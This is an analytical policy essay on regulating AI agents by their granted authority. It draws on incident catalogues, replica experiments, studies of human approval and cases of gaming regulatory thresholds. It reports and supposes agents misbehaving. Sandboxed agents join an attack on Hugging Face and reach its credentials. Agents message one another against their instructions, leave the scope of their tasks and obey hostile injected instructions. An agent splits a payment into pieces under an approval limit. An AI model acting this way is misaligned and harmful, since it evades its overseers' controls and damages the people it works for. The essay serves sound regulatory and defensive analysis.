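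A month later, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from outside systems. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages, and 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where they reached internal datasets and service credentials. No attacker directed them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) bases this account on reports by the companies and an outside investigator.

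The agents in both cases were granted little authority. One was apparently assigned only to gather information, and the others were allowed to act only inside a closed environment. The specimen rule would probably have put them all in Tier 1, which carries the lightest duties.

Wang and colleagues' catalogue indicates the rough size of each group. It contains 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, of which 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. In 51 of the 72, the agent acted on the wrong target, had high-impact powers that nobody checked, or disregarded a rule in its instructions. In 10, it went beyond its task. These labels describe causes rather than permissions, so a few cases may belong in the other group.

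Of the 27 incidents in the full catalogue in which an agent acted outside its scope, 21 happened in AI companies' own evaluations. That may partly reflect how closely companies watch their own tests. But it also means the agents most likely to exceed their permissions are often ones no customer has deployed, so rules for deployers wouldn't reach them.

### Why incident lists give no harm rate

A harm rate is the number of agents of a given kind that caused harm divided by the number in use. Incident lists give a biased count of the agents that caused harm and no count of the agents in use. Suppose a list contains 50 incidents with agents that can delete files and 5 with agents that can only read them. If a million of the first kind and 10,000 of the second were in use, the read-only agents would be ten times as likely to cause an incident.

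The incident lists differ in what they count. Wang and colleagues have 199 incidents, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has 487 records going back to 2022, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses 695 incidents from databases built largely on media reports. Companies that disclose their problems look worse than those that don't, and hardly anybody reports cases where a limit on an agent worked.

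Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, show that such data can exaggerate the link between autonomy and harm. In records where a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8% of cases with simple assistants and 54% of cases with fully autonomous agents. But many of the records on assistants came from researchers who had found a flaw before anyone got hurt, while more of those on autonomous agents came from accidents and attacks. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in their full catalogue the same mix of sources, the share of cases with real harm was 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents.

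They couldn't run even this flawed comparison for authority because too few reports state what the agent was permitted to do, whether anyone could reverse the damage, or how much money was lost. The registry's field for the agent's access to tools is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. Requiring deployers to report incidents and list the agent's permissions would fill much of this gap.

### Changing the hazard and changing the model

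Experiments can partly make up for the missing rates. Wang and colleagues built 108 offline replicas of reported incidents. Each has a task, some tools and the hazard that the original report blamed, such as a set of software tests that shares a database with the live site. Nearly all the replicas also have a control version, usually identical except that the hazard is missing. In the Replit replica, for instance, the tests in the control version use a temporary database. For a model M, the effect of the hazard is then:

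**effect of hazard = P(harm with M, hazard present) − P(harm with M, hazard removed)**

Wang and colleagues ran five current models three times in each version, and software checked for damage afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it, so the hazard raised the rate of harm by about 18 percentage points.

| Cause of the original incident | Replicas | Harm with the safest model | Harm with the least safe model | Highest harm rate without the hazard |
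| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All causes | 108 | 18% | 33% | 1% |
| High-impact powers that nobody checked | 19 | 29% | 44% | 3% |
| Action on the wrong target | 10 | 17% | 21% | 0% |
| Agent left the scope of its task | 9 | 21% | 45% | 0% |
| Hostile instructions in content | 43 | 0% | 28% | 1% |
| Agent disregarded a rule | 8 | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Removing the hazard cut harm almost to zero for every model, while replacing the least safe model with the safest cut it by a little under half. This is the best available evidence for tiers based on authority, because many of the hazards are valuable things within the agent's reach. It is also consistent with the expected-loss model, in which changing permissions reduced expected loss more than using a better model did.

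The table also shows that the choice of model matters most when agents receive hostile instructions. The safest model never followed them in these runs, while the least safe did so in more than a quarter. All five models picked the wrong target about equally often, so a deployer can't avoid that mistake by choosing a different one of the five. Older models did worse on some tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, repeated a mistaken $441,000 transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet, which none of the five current models did.

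Every replica copies a situation in which an agent had already failed, so these percentages don't describe ordinary work. Some of the hazards, such as a misleading web page, also aren't permissions.

### From permitted actions to actual reach

Stein found that general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, drove most of the growth in tools that change things. A permission list is a poor guide to what such agents can do. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking the user. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Each appears on the list as a single permission, even though a program can do almost anything its user can do.

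Software may also fail to enforce its settings. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes a test in which a user set email drafting to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, but a log entry indicated that creating a draft required no approval. A regulator who checked only the settings page would have recorded a safeguard that wasn't working.

Hostile instructions let an attacker use an agent's authority. They are the most common cause in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, accounting for 82 of the 199 incidents, but nearly all of these are demonstrations by researchers. Of the 72 incidents with real harm, only 2 involved hostile instructions, and 62 had no attacker. So far, agents' own mistakes seem to do more damage than attackers, though data theft is easier to miss than a deleted database. Zhong and colleagues could tell in some reports whether the affected user noticed, and in 8%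 of those the user never did.

Even a single agent can leak data by combining permissions that are harmless separately, such as reading a customer database and sending email. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) notes that ordinary access control can remove either permission but can't allow both while forbidding the combination. The paper offers a framework rather than data, and two of its authors work for a company in this field.

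Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues built and tested a partial remedy in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all pass inspection, but the request still breaks the user's rule.

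Their monitor works by tracking where each file came from:

1. Software outside the model records every action the agent takes.
2. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor assumes that the file may contain material from everything the agent used to make it.
3. Before the agent sends or shares anything, the monitor compares the file's history with the user's rule.
4. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if part of the history is missing, "unknown".

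In a test, the monitor caught 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of one agent's harmful actions that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The second step resembles Miller and Shapiro's cautious outer bound on authority and has the same drawback, because a file may count as sensitive even when it contains nothing sensitive.

Delegation can spread such a combination across several agents. The specimen rule counts linked agents as one, but this is hard to apply when they belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation controls, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Only the first kind has an owner who can see and limit all the permissions.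 A shop whose agent negotiates with a supplier's agent can't list or change what the supplier's agent may do.

Instructions don't reliably stop agents from communicating either. In their partial replica of the Hugging Face incident, Wang and colleagues gave 50 agents a task they couldn't finish alone and told them not to message other workers, but 39 posted messages anyway. A law that counts linked agents together should therefore define links by whether agents can exchange messages, not by whether their instructions allow it.

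### Does human approval justify a lower tier?

Under the specimen rule, an action that needs a person's approval counts one tier lower. Lowering the tier makes sense only if people refuse bad requests. In an experiment for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task while an agent asked for permission to run commands. Partway through, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

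Anthropic had a reason to publish this result, since it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. But the company's data on real use are consistent with this result. Users approve 97% of permission requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless.

Results were better in other experiments, but still not good. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 960 requests, half of which broke the user's rules. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the bad requests. With a screen that restated the user's original rule and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24%, but they took twice as long over each decision and turned down slightly more of the legitimate requests. Bad requests are much rarer in real work, so people there are probably less alert than these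 volunteers were.

Letting people write their own rules in advance doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then mostly said yes when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

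People who had no standing rules and judged every action separately blocked about 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions. In Yan's study they also did slightly better than an automated reviewer, while Anthropic found the opposite. This may be because Yan's participants judged everyday actions such as purchases and emails, while Anthropic's testers had to spot a dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

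In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how much time they had and how much the task mattered. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

These findings undermine the assumption that the bookkeeper in the example would catch four in five mistakes. If the bookkeeper caught only 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the accounting firm's expected loss would be about £2,100 a month instead of £672, close to the £2,400 expected without approvals. A real bookkeeper would probably do better than the testers, because the firm's agent asks for approval only about five times a working day and the bookkeeper can compare each request with an invoice. People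 also seem to pay more attention when a request means something to them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests.

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because experienced users supervise by interrupting instead. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The argument is fair for work that people can undo, but much weaker for irreversible actions, since the PocketOS agent acted in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to interrupt.

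It is therefore hard to justify a lower tier on the approval step alone, even if no firm adds one just to lower its tier. A deployer could qualify for the lower tier by planting harmless test requests that the approver should refuse and recording how many are refused. If the bookkeeper refuses 16 of 20 planted payments, the firm has some evidence that the bookkeeper stops four in five bad payments. Without a test like this, the payment limit that the bank enforces should decide the tier.

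### What a tier has to measure

An agent's tier should depend on its effective authority. To estimate this, inspectors can start by checking what other software would let the agent do with its credentials, whatever their stated purpose. If the deployer relies on a limit to that authority, it should have to prove that other software enforces the limit. An agent with unrestricted use of an ordinary office computer would then be in Tier 3 until someone confined it to a restricted account.

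Reversibility also needs a stricter test. At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups along with the data, so a backup should count towards a lower tier only if the agent cannot delete it.

Combinations of permissions matter as much as single permissions. The specimen rule puts an agent in Tier 2 if it can read confidential data or send messages outside the organisation. An agent that can do both, and also reads text from strangers, can leak the data if it follows instructions in that text. It belongs in Tier 3 unless a monitor like that of Hossain and colleagues stands between the data and the outside world.

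Duties have to account for a model's capability as well as its authority, partly because capability affects the error rate. Models differ little in how often they pick the wrong target but a great deal in how often they obey hostile instructions. A deployer whose agent reads outside content should therefore have to use a model whose developer has published good test results on resisting such instructions.

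The other is the reliability of the limits, which can fail for capable models, as the Medicare and Hugging Face cases show. For such models, a short list of permissions shouldn't be enough for Tier 1. The developer should first have to test the model in restricted environments and show that it stays within the kind of limits the deployer relies on. Developers' own experiments need duties based on capability alone, because an agent in a sandbox has almost no granted authority, and the sandbox may not contain it.

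## How thresholds are gamed

A deployer that knows how inspectors will measure its agent's authority can configure the agent to suit the measurement. Sometimes this makes the agent safer, but sometimes it reduces the deployer's duties without reducing the damage the agent can do.

### What a firm gains just below a threshold

A threshold turns a small difference between two firms into a large difference in duties. A firm that would otherwise be slightly above it has a reason to get below it, or to appear to, whenever:

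**cost of avoidance < cost of the duties avoided**

Firms far above the threshold rarely try to get below it, because that would cost too much. Most firms that do try start just above it and end up bunched just below it. The amount of bunching depends on the cost of complying with the duties and the cost of avoiding them, so little bunching may mean that compliance is cheap or that avoidance is difficult.

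Suppose that Tier 3 duties would cost the accounting firm £4,000 a year (an invented figure), and that whether they applied depended only on the size of each payment. To avoid the duties, the firm could have its bank hold every payment above £500 for the bookkeeper to check, which would cost about £400 a year in the bookkeeper's time. Careful checks would cut the expected loss from £2,400 a month to £672. Or the firm could tell the agent to split every larger invoice into payments of £500 or less. The larger payments average £5,400, so each would become about 11 small ones. Splitting them would cost almost nothing, but an agent with the wrong bank details would send all 11 to the wrong account, so the expected loss would stay at £2,400 a month.

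Both methods put the firm in a lower tier. Holding payments for approval is what the legislature wanted, so nobody should object that the firm did it to save money. Splitting payments changes only the firm's classification, and its clients lose the protection of the Tier 3 duties. Avoidance can also make a product more dangerous than it would have been with no threshold, as happened with cars in Japan.

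### Heavier cars in Japan

*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) studies rules whose strictness depends on a feature other than the one the government wants to change. Japan, for example, sets easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, and the targets fall in steps as weight increases. Under the older of the two standards the paper examines, the target dropped from 13 km per litre to 10.5 when a car's weight reached 1,520 kg.

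In their model, such a rule works like a subsidy on weight. The subsidy equals the value to the carmaker of a slightly easier target, multiplied by how fast the target falls as weight rises. The resulting waste is roughly:

**waste ≈ ½ × response of weight to the subsidy × (subsidy)²**

Doubling the subsidy therefore quadruples the waste, but there is no waste if the subsidy depends on a feature that producers can't alter. The rule also has the benefit of evening out compliance costs between makers of light and heavy cars. Ito and Sallee show that letting companies trade credits would achieve this without the distortion.

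Their data cover every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the models into 10 kg bands, fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the steps, and compared the curve with the actual number of models at each step. There were 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted at 1,520 kg, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved too, which is hard to explain except as a response to the rule.

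Manufacturers had made about 10% of car models heavier to qualify for an easier target, adding 110 kg on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the rule partly defeated its own purpose. They are also more dangerous to people outside them, and Ito and Sallee estimate that the extra deaths cost about $1 billion a year. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes that all models sold equally well.

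An authority rule has two advantages over Japan's. Its duties get heavier as authority grows, so a firm that wants lighter duties has to give its agent less authority, which is safer. Authority is also one of the causes of the harm. Ito and Sallee note that when a government can't target a harm directly, the best policy may well depend on a feature linked to it. Regulators of AI agents are in that position because they can't observe an agent's expected loss in advance. Both advantages disappear if a firm can change its measured authority without changing what its agent can do.

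### Firms near a size threshold

French firms take on many duties at 50 employees, including a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties using tax records for 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but the French records show a spike at 49 employees, a gap until about 59, and fewer firms than expected at every size above that.

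Garicano and colleagues infer from these departures that the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total cost at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The tax estimate depends heavily on how quickly firms become less efficient as they grow, and ranges from 0.7% to 5.9% under other assumptions.

The tax records use each firm's own count of its employees. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) uses payroll records instead, which are hard to falsify because wrong entries bring heavy fines. In the payroll records, the spike in firms with 49 employees disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce rose from about 50% to 70% right at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, firms with 51 left out two, and so on, which brought their reported count to 49.

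The false number had practical effects even though the law uses a different number. Few people outside a firm can see its payroll, so unions and employees rely on the published figure. The share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25% to 60% when the reported size passed 49, but hardly changed when the real size passed 49. Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms that under-reported grew about as fast as similar firms that didn't.

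Garicano and colleagues had already tried payroll data and obtained similar estimates, because their result depends mostly on the shortage of larger firms and less on the spike. This is a fair defence of their method, but their model assumes that firms above the threshold bear the duties. Many evidently don't, so their estimate of 3.4% of GDP is probably too high. The spike seems to reflect mostly a change in how firms report their size.

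For comparison, US public companies make real changes to stay below regulatory thresholds. Several of their duties depend on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. A company with a float below $75 million, for instance, needn't pay an outside auditor to vouch for its internal controls. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) collected the floats that companies reported from 1994 to 2018 and found bunching below $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. It found no bunching before a threshold existed or after the government removed it.

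Companies got under the thresholds mainly by replacing shares with debt, without changing their operations. Investors lost the extra disclosure or audit, and the companies had more debt than they would otherwise have chosen. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) estimate that each set of duties costs companies near the threshold between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value.

Other estimates suggest a smaller effect. Dharmapala calculates that companies near the $75 million threshold cut their float by only about $1.7 million. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* finds modest bunching there from 2003 to 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015. It adds that bunching alone can't reveal what the duties cost, because nobody can observe what companies spend to manage their float.

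Developer-size thresholds for AI would probably be gamed less than the French ones. Auditors check revenue, and a company with $5 billion in sales can't plausibly report $499 million. California also counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't get under the threshold by splitting into smaller companies. A threshold based on research spending is easier to game, because a company can relabel some of its research as product support.

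### Training below a compute threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways AI developers can make a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold, and suggests a fix for each.

| Technique | How it works | Possible saving in counted training compute | Suggested repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy fine-tuning | The developer trains a model to just under the threshold, then trains it further | The further training, if the law doesn't count it | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
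| Model reuse | A new "student" model learns from an existing "teacher" | Up to about 90% | Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, or set a threshold ten times lower for students |
| Model expansion | The developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to match |
| More computation per request | The model works longer on each answer | About 99%, if each request uses 100 to 1,000 times more computation | Convert the excess into training compute and add it |

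The EU and California have largely closed the fine-tuning loophole by counting fine-tuning computation toward their thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos would exempt fine-tuning that uses less than 15% of the computation in the model's original training, because thousands of people adapt models cheaply and regulators couldn't track them all. They chose 15% because earlier research on how models improve with training implies that about this much extra computation measurably improves general ability.

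The proposed exemption now looks too generous. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training used less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pretraining, so the exemption would have applied to it.

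Model reuse is harder to deal with. A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student model trained from it that falls below the threshold. Under SB 53, the developer would still count as a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but the student would need no transparency report. Epoch AI notes that regulators usually count only the compute used to train the student itself. In an early example, a student kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the computation.

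Changes like these don't reduce the risk, since a model trained with less compute can do about as much as one trained with more. But developers also have commercial reasons to use the same techniques, because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations, which the company attributes to efficiency. A regulator that saw only the compute totals couldn't tell whether a developer was trying to improve efficiency or avoid the threshold.

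Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do but report no case of a developer doing it to escape a rule. It would be difficult to test whether models cluster just below the thresholds, because few models are near them and companies rarely publish their compute. Cost also limits heavy use of computation per request, since the developer pays for it every time a customer asks a question.

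### Drones under 250 grams

Drone makers have openly designed products around a weight threshold. Recreational pilots in the United States must register drones of 250 grams or more. A government task force chose the figure in 2015 by estimating how much energy a falling drone would need to kill someone. The task force associated an 80-joule blow to the head with a 30% chance of death, and a 250-gram object falling at 25 metres per second carries about 78 joules.

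In 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI released the Mavic Mini, which weighs 249 grams. Japan's threshold was then 200 grams, so DJI sold a 199-gram version there with a smaller battery and a much shorter flight time. This is a clear case of bunching, but it is mostly harmless because the makers avoided registration by reducing the danger that the threshold is meant to track. At the same speed, a 249-gram drone hits with 42% less energy than a 430-gram one such as DJI's earlier Mavic Air.

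Weight doesn't measure a drone's other dangers, though. A 249-gram drone can film through a bedroom window or fly near a runway. To address the filming, the EU also requires operators of lighter drones to register if the drone has a camera and is not a toy. Buyers can also change a drone's weight after purchase. DJI sold a larger battery that takes a later model in the series over 250 grams. Similarly, a deployer can add a tool to an agent that was in Tier 1 when the vendor delivered it.

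### Cash deposits and contactless cards

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Several transactions on one day count as one if the bank knows that they are for the same person. People who wanted to avoid a report therefore spread their deposits over several days or banks. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions for that purpose, even if the money came from a legal source.

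The offence of splitting transactions depends on a person's purpose, which has caused problems. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a Reno casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, and the law then caught many shopkeepers and restaurant owners. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined a sample of seizures for splitting and found that, where the source of the money was clear, about nine in ten involved legally earned money. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

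European payment rules limit splitting by counting payments, whatever the customer's purpose. Customers normally have to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a card and a PIN. A contactless payment of up to €50 is exempt unless earlier exempt payments since the last full identity check total more than €150 or number more than five. The bank chooses which of these two limits to apply. The corresponding figures for online payments are €30, €100 and five. A thief with a stolen card can still make small purchases, but can't repeat them until they add up to a large sum.

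### Cars with a nominal driver

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person constantly watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the person may look away until the car signals them to take over. California's rules for autonomous vehicles apply from Level 3 up and require a permit, insurance and collision reports for testing.

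In 2020 and 2021, Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its system for city streets, sold as part of "Full Self-Driving", was at Level 2 and that it expected the finished version to stay there. The cars could turn at junctions and stop at traffic lights, but a driver was responsible for supervising them, so Tesla didn't need a permit for autonomous testing. The label may well have been accurate, since the system needed supervision, but it depended on the role Tesla assigned to drivers, whether or not they performed it.

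Many drivers apparently didn't pay enough attention. In 2024 the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler Level 2 system, after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part, and concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for what the system let them do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen those checks.

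Keeping a nominal supervisor can be worse than changing a label, because the manufacturer avoids duties, the driver takes the blame for mistakes that are hard to catch, and a system that usually works encourages people to stop watching. NHTSA's figures can't show whether the label caused more crashes, since no comparable group of cars was under the stricter rules. The agency has at least made its data depend less on the level by requiring manufacturers, since 2021, to report serious crashes with Level 2 systems as well as with more automated ones.

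### Fifty payments of $990

Ratzlaf had to go from bank to bank to split his cash, but an AI agent can split a payment with a few lines of code. Suppose a company lets its agent pay up to $1,000 at a time without approval. An invoice arrives for $49,500, and the agent sends 50 payments of $990. Each payment is under the limit, so no person sees any of them. This can happen without anyone planning it, because an agent whose $49,500 payment is refused may try smaller amounts to finish its task.

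Different limits change the result as follows, if nobody approves anything:

| Limits on unapproved payments | Most the company can lose in a day, in payments of $990 | Time to send $49,500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 per payment | No ceiling except the balance | Minutes |
| The same, plus $5,000 a day for each agent | $4,950 | 10 days |
| The same, but the company runs ten such agents | $49,500 | One day |
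| $1,000 per payment, plus $5,000 a day for the whole company | $4,950, however many agents it runs | 10 days |
| The same, plus $10,000 in any 30 days to one payee | $4,950 | About four months to one payee |

A daily limit gives the company ten days to notice the transfer but doesn't stop it. The limit has to apply to the company's money as a whole, because ten agents with separate limits could complete the transfer in one day. A limit per payee helps only if the agent can't add payees. Otherwise it could send $9,900 to each of five accounts, and the transfer would again take ten days. The bank should therefore require approval for new payees.

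The European counter would add a useful check. If the agent needed a person's approval for its next payment once it had spent about $5,000, and each approval reset the counter to zero, it would need approval for every sixth payment, or eight times in all. Each time, the bookkeeper could see that the last five payments went to the same supplier, which would make it easier to decide sensibly than if they had to approve all 50 payments one by one.

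Cumulative limits also restrict honest firms. A wholesaler that pays 40 suppliers $300 each on an ordinary day spends $12,000 and would exceed the daily limit. It could ask for a higher limit on payments to suppliers it has used for years, where the risk is lower, and keep the low limit for all other payments.

### Closing the gaps in the specimen rule

The specimen rule already has a daily limit of £5,000, which limits how much a deployer could gain by simple splitting. The rule would still be easy to game in other ways.

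**Splitting across agents.** The rule combines agents only if they can pass data or tasks to one another. A company could therefore keep ten payment agents in Tier 2 by giving them separate lists of suppliers and no contact with one another, even though together they could pay out £50,000 a day. To prevent this, the rule should add up the payment limits of all agents run by a deployer and its affiliated companies, linked or not. The same approach would be excessive for access to data. A bank may have hundreds of agents that never communicate, and treating them as one would put every harmless scheduling tool in Tier 3. For combinations such as reading confidential files and sending email, it makes more sense to combine agents only if they can exchange information.

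A deployer could make an agent's authority look smaller by putting ordinary software between the agent and its effects. For example, the agent could write payment instructions to a shared folder, and a fixed script could send them to the bank every hour. On paper, the agent only creates files that staff can delete, which belongs in Tier 1. A rule based on effective authority would count the payments, because the agent can bring them about. Such a rule is the strongest countermeasure, but it requires someone to trace what happens to the agent's output, and a deployer may not know that a colleague's script picks it up.

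**Vague permissions.** A permission called "manage supplier records" might let an agent correct a supplier's phone number or change the bank account where the supplier is paid. Regulators should classify a permission by the most serious action the software would accept under it. Deployers would then have a reason to write narrow permissions, since vague ones would bring stricter duties.

The specimen rule's discount for human approval encourages the same gaming as the Level 2 label. A firm could name a token approver who has no time to check requests. Planted test requests would expose this, but only if someone other than the deployer designs them, because a deployer could make the bad requests obvious.

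Deployers can game a threshold that is checked only on certain dates. US companies measure their public float on one day each year, so only their size on that day counts. An agent's permissions are much easier to change than a company's public float. A deployer could raise a payment limit on Friday evening, run a large batch of payments over the weekend and lower the limit before anyone checks. The tier should depend on the highest limit in force during the previous 90 days, which the bank's records can show.

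A legislature could add a general clause that lets the regulator ignore any arrangement whose main purpose is to lower an agent's tier without reducing its authority. Tax law in many countries has a similar clause. Experience with cash deposits suggests using it sparingly, because purpose is hard to prove when a person splits a deposit, and harder when an agent splits a payment without its owner's knowledge. The law should rely mainly on mechanical limits and reserve penalties for deployers that hide permissions or falsify records.

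The French case also gives a reason to use records that the deployer doesn't control. Firms misreported their size where a false number carried no penalty and outsiders had nothing to check it against, but they reported accurately to the payroll system. Banks, email providers and cloud companies hold the equivalent of payroll records for agents, because they know which requests each credential allows. A regulator that relied on the deployer's own form would probably see a spike in reports at £5,000 a day that mostly didn't reflect the agents' real authority.

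### Steps and slopes

A firm gains most from gaming a threshold when many duties begin there at once. If duties costing £4,000 a year begin when an agent can spend more than £5,000 a day without approval, a firm that needs £5,200 will look hard for a way to stay below the threshold. Duties that grow gradually remove most of this incentive. If deployers had to hold financial backing equal to three days of unapproved spending, the same firm would need only £600 more backing at £5,200 a day than at £5,000, and few firms would redesign anything to avoid that.

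A rule that rises or falls smoothly, with no threshold, still changes behaviour. The fuel-economy targets that the United States adopted for 2012 fall smoothly as cars get larger, and Ito and Sallee point out that makers still have a reason to enlarge them. This kind of incentive is less of a problem for a rule based on authority, because duties that rise gradually with authority give every deployer a small reason to give its agents less, which is the intended result. A smooth rule also produces no cluster of cases just below a threshold. That matters a good deal if deployers can understate the authority they give their agents, because regulators would lose one of their better warning signs.

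Some duties, such as registration and outside testing, apply either in full or not at all. Lawmakers can spread these duties over several thresholds so that no single one is expensive to cross. For instance, registration could begin at a limit of £5,000 a day, insurance could grow with the limit, and yearly outside tests could begin at £50,000.

Lawmakers can also delay the duties. France now applies some of its duties only after a firm has exceeded 50 employees for five years in a row, which spares a firm that passes the threshold only briefly. Such a delay would be a mistake for an AI agent, because the agent can empty an account on the first day it has a higher limit.

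Regulators should also be careful not to treat all bunching as gaming. If thousands of deployers asked their banks for a limit of exactly £5,000 a day, the data would look like the French spike. But each firm would have really restricted what it could lose, as long as its bank enforced the limit across all its agents.

### Which gaming does the most harm

Gaming a threshold does more harm when it is easy, when the danger remains or grows afterward, and when the duties avoided were important. By these criteria, the variables used to set tiers rank roughly as follows, from worst to best.

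| Tiering variable | Easiest way to game it | Effect on the danger | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy label | Keep a nominal supervisor | Same or greater, with the blame on someone who can't prevent the harm | Moderate: crash investigations, but no comparison group |
| Authority, measured per action | Split the action, or divide it among agents | Unchanged | Moderate: long experience with cash, none with agents |
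| Training compute | Teach a small model with a large one | Largely unchanged | Weak on behaviour: technical estimates, no observed cases |
| Intended use | Describe a narrower purpose in the instructions | Unchanged | Weak: follows from the wording of the law |
| Developer size | Misreport, or rearrange finances | Mostly unchanged, but only firms near the threshold can do it | Strong that it happens; disputed how much it costs |
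| Authority, with cumulative limits that outside software enforces | Reduce the permissions | Lower | Indirect: payment limits and drones |

Few developers could game a compute threshold, but the duties they would escape concern the worst possible outcomes. Compute's rank therefore depends on how likely catastrophic harm is, and someone who thinks it fairly likely should rank compute first.

Authority appears near both ends of the table because its position depends on how the law measures it. A limit on single payments is among the easiest thresholds to game, since software can easily split a payment into smaller ones. A bank-enforced limit on the total that a deployer's agents can spend is hard to stay under without spending less. Other kinds of authority are harder to add up because there is no agreed unit for deleted files or sent emails. Cumulative limits on those would have to count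 actions, even though one email to the wrong person can do more harm than a thousand newsletters.

The Japanese study provides the best evidence that producers will alter a product to suit a threshold, because the bunching moved when the government moved the thresholds. The French studies best show the risk of relying on self-reported numbers. No equivalent study of AI agents is possible until some country makes duties depend on authority, and by then many deployers will already have chosen their agents' limits with the thresholds in mind. A legislature that wants to measure the effect should have banks and software providers record agents' limits for about a year before it announces where the tiers will begin.

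## Can regulators and firms apply the tiers?

A threshold is of little use if two officials would put the same agent in different tiers, even if it is hard to game. To place an agent, someone has to decide where one system ends and the next begins, measure the variable the tiers are based on, match the result to a tier, and repeat the process when the agent changes. A regulator also needs a way to check the result without redoing all the work.

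| | Training compute | Developer size | Use | Granted authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can outsiders observe it? | Poorly; public estimates can be far off | Yes for revenue, less so for research spending | Partly, from sales material and instructions | Partly, from access-control records |
| How many parties? | A handful of developers | A handful of developers | Thousands of providers and many more deployers | Potentially anyone who runs an agent |
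| Do assessors agree? | Yes, once the law says what to count | Yes | Often not | Probably on payment limits, less on reversibility |
| How fast does it change? | Fixed until the developer trains the model further | Yearly | Whenever a user sets a new kind of task | Daily or faster |
| Who has the information? | The developer | The developer and its auditors | Provider and deployer, each in part | Deployer, platform, bank or other tool provider |

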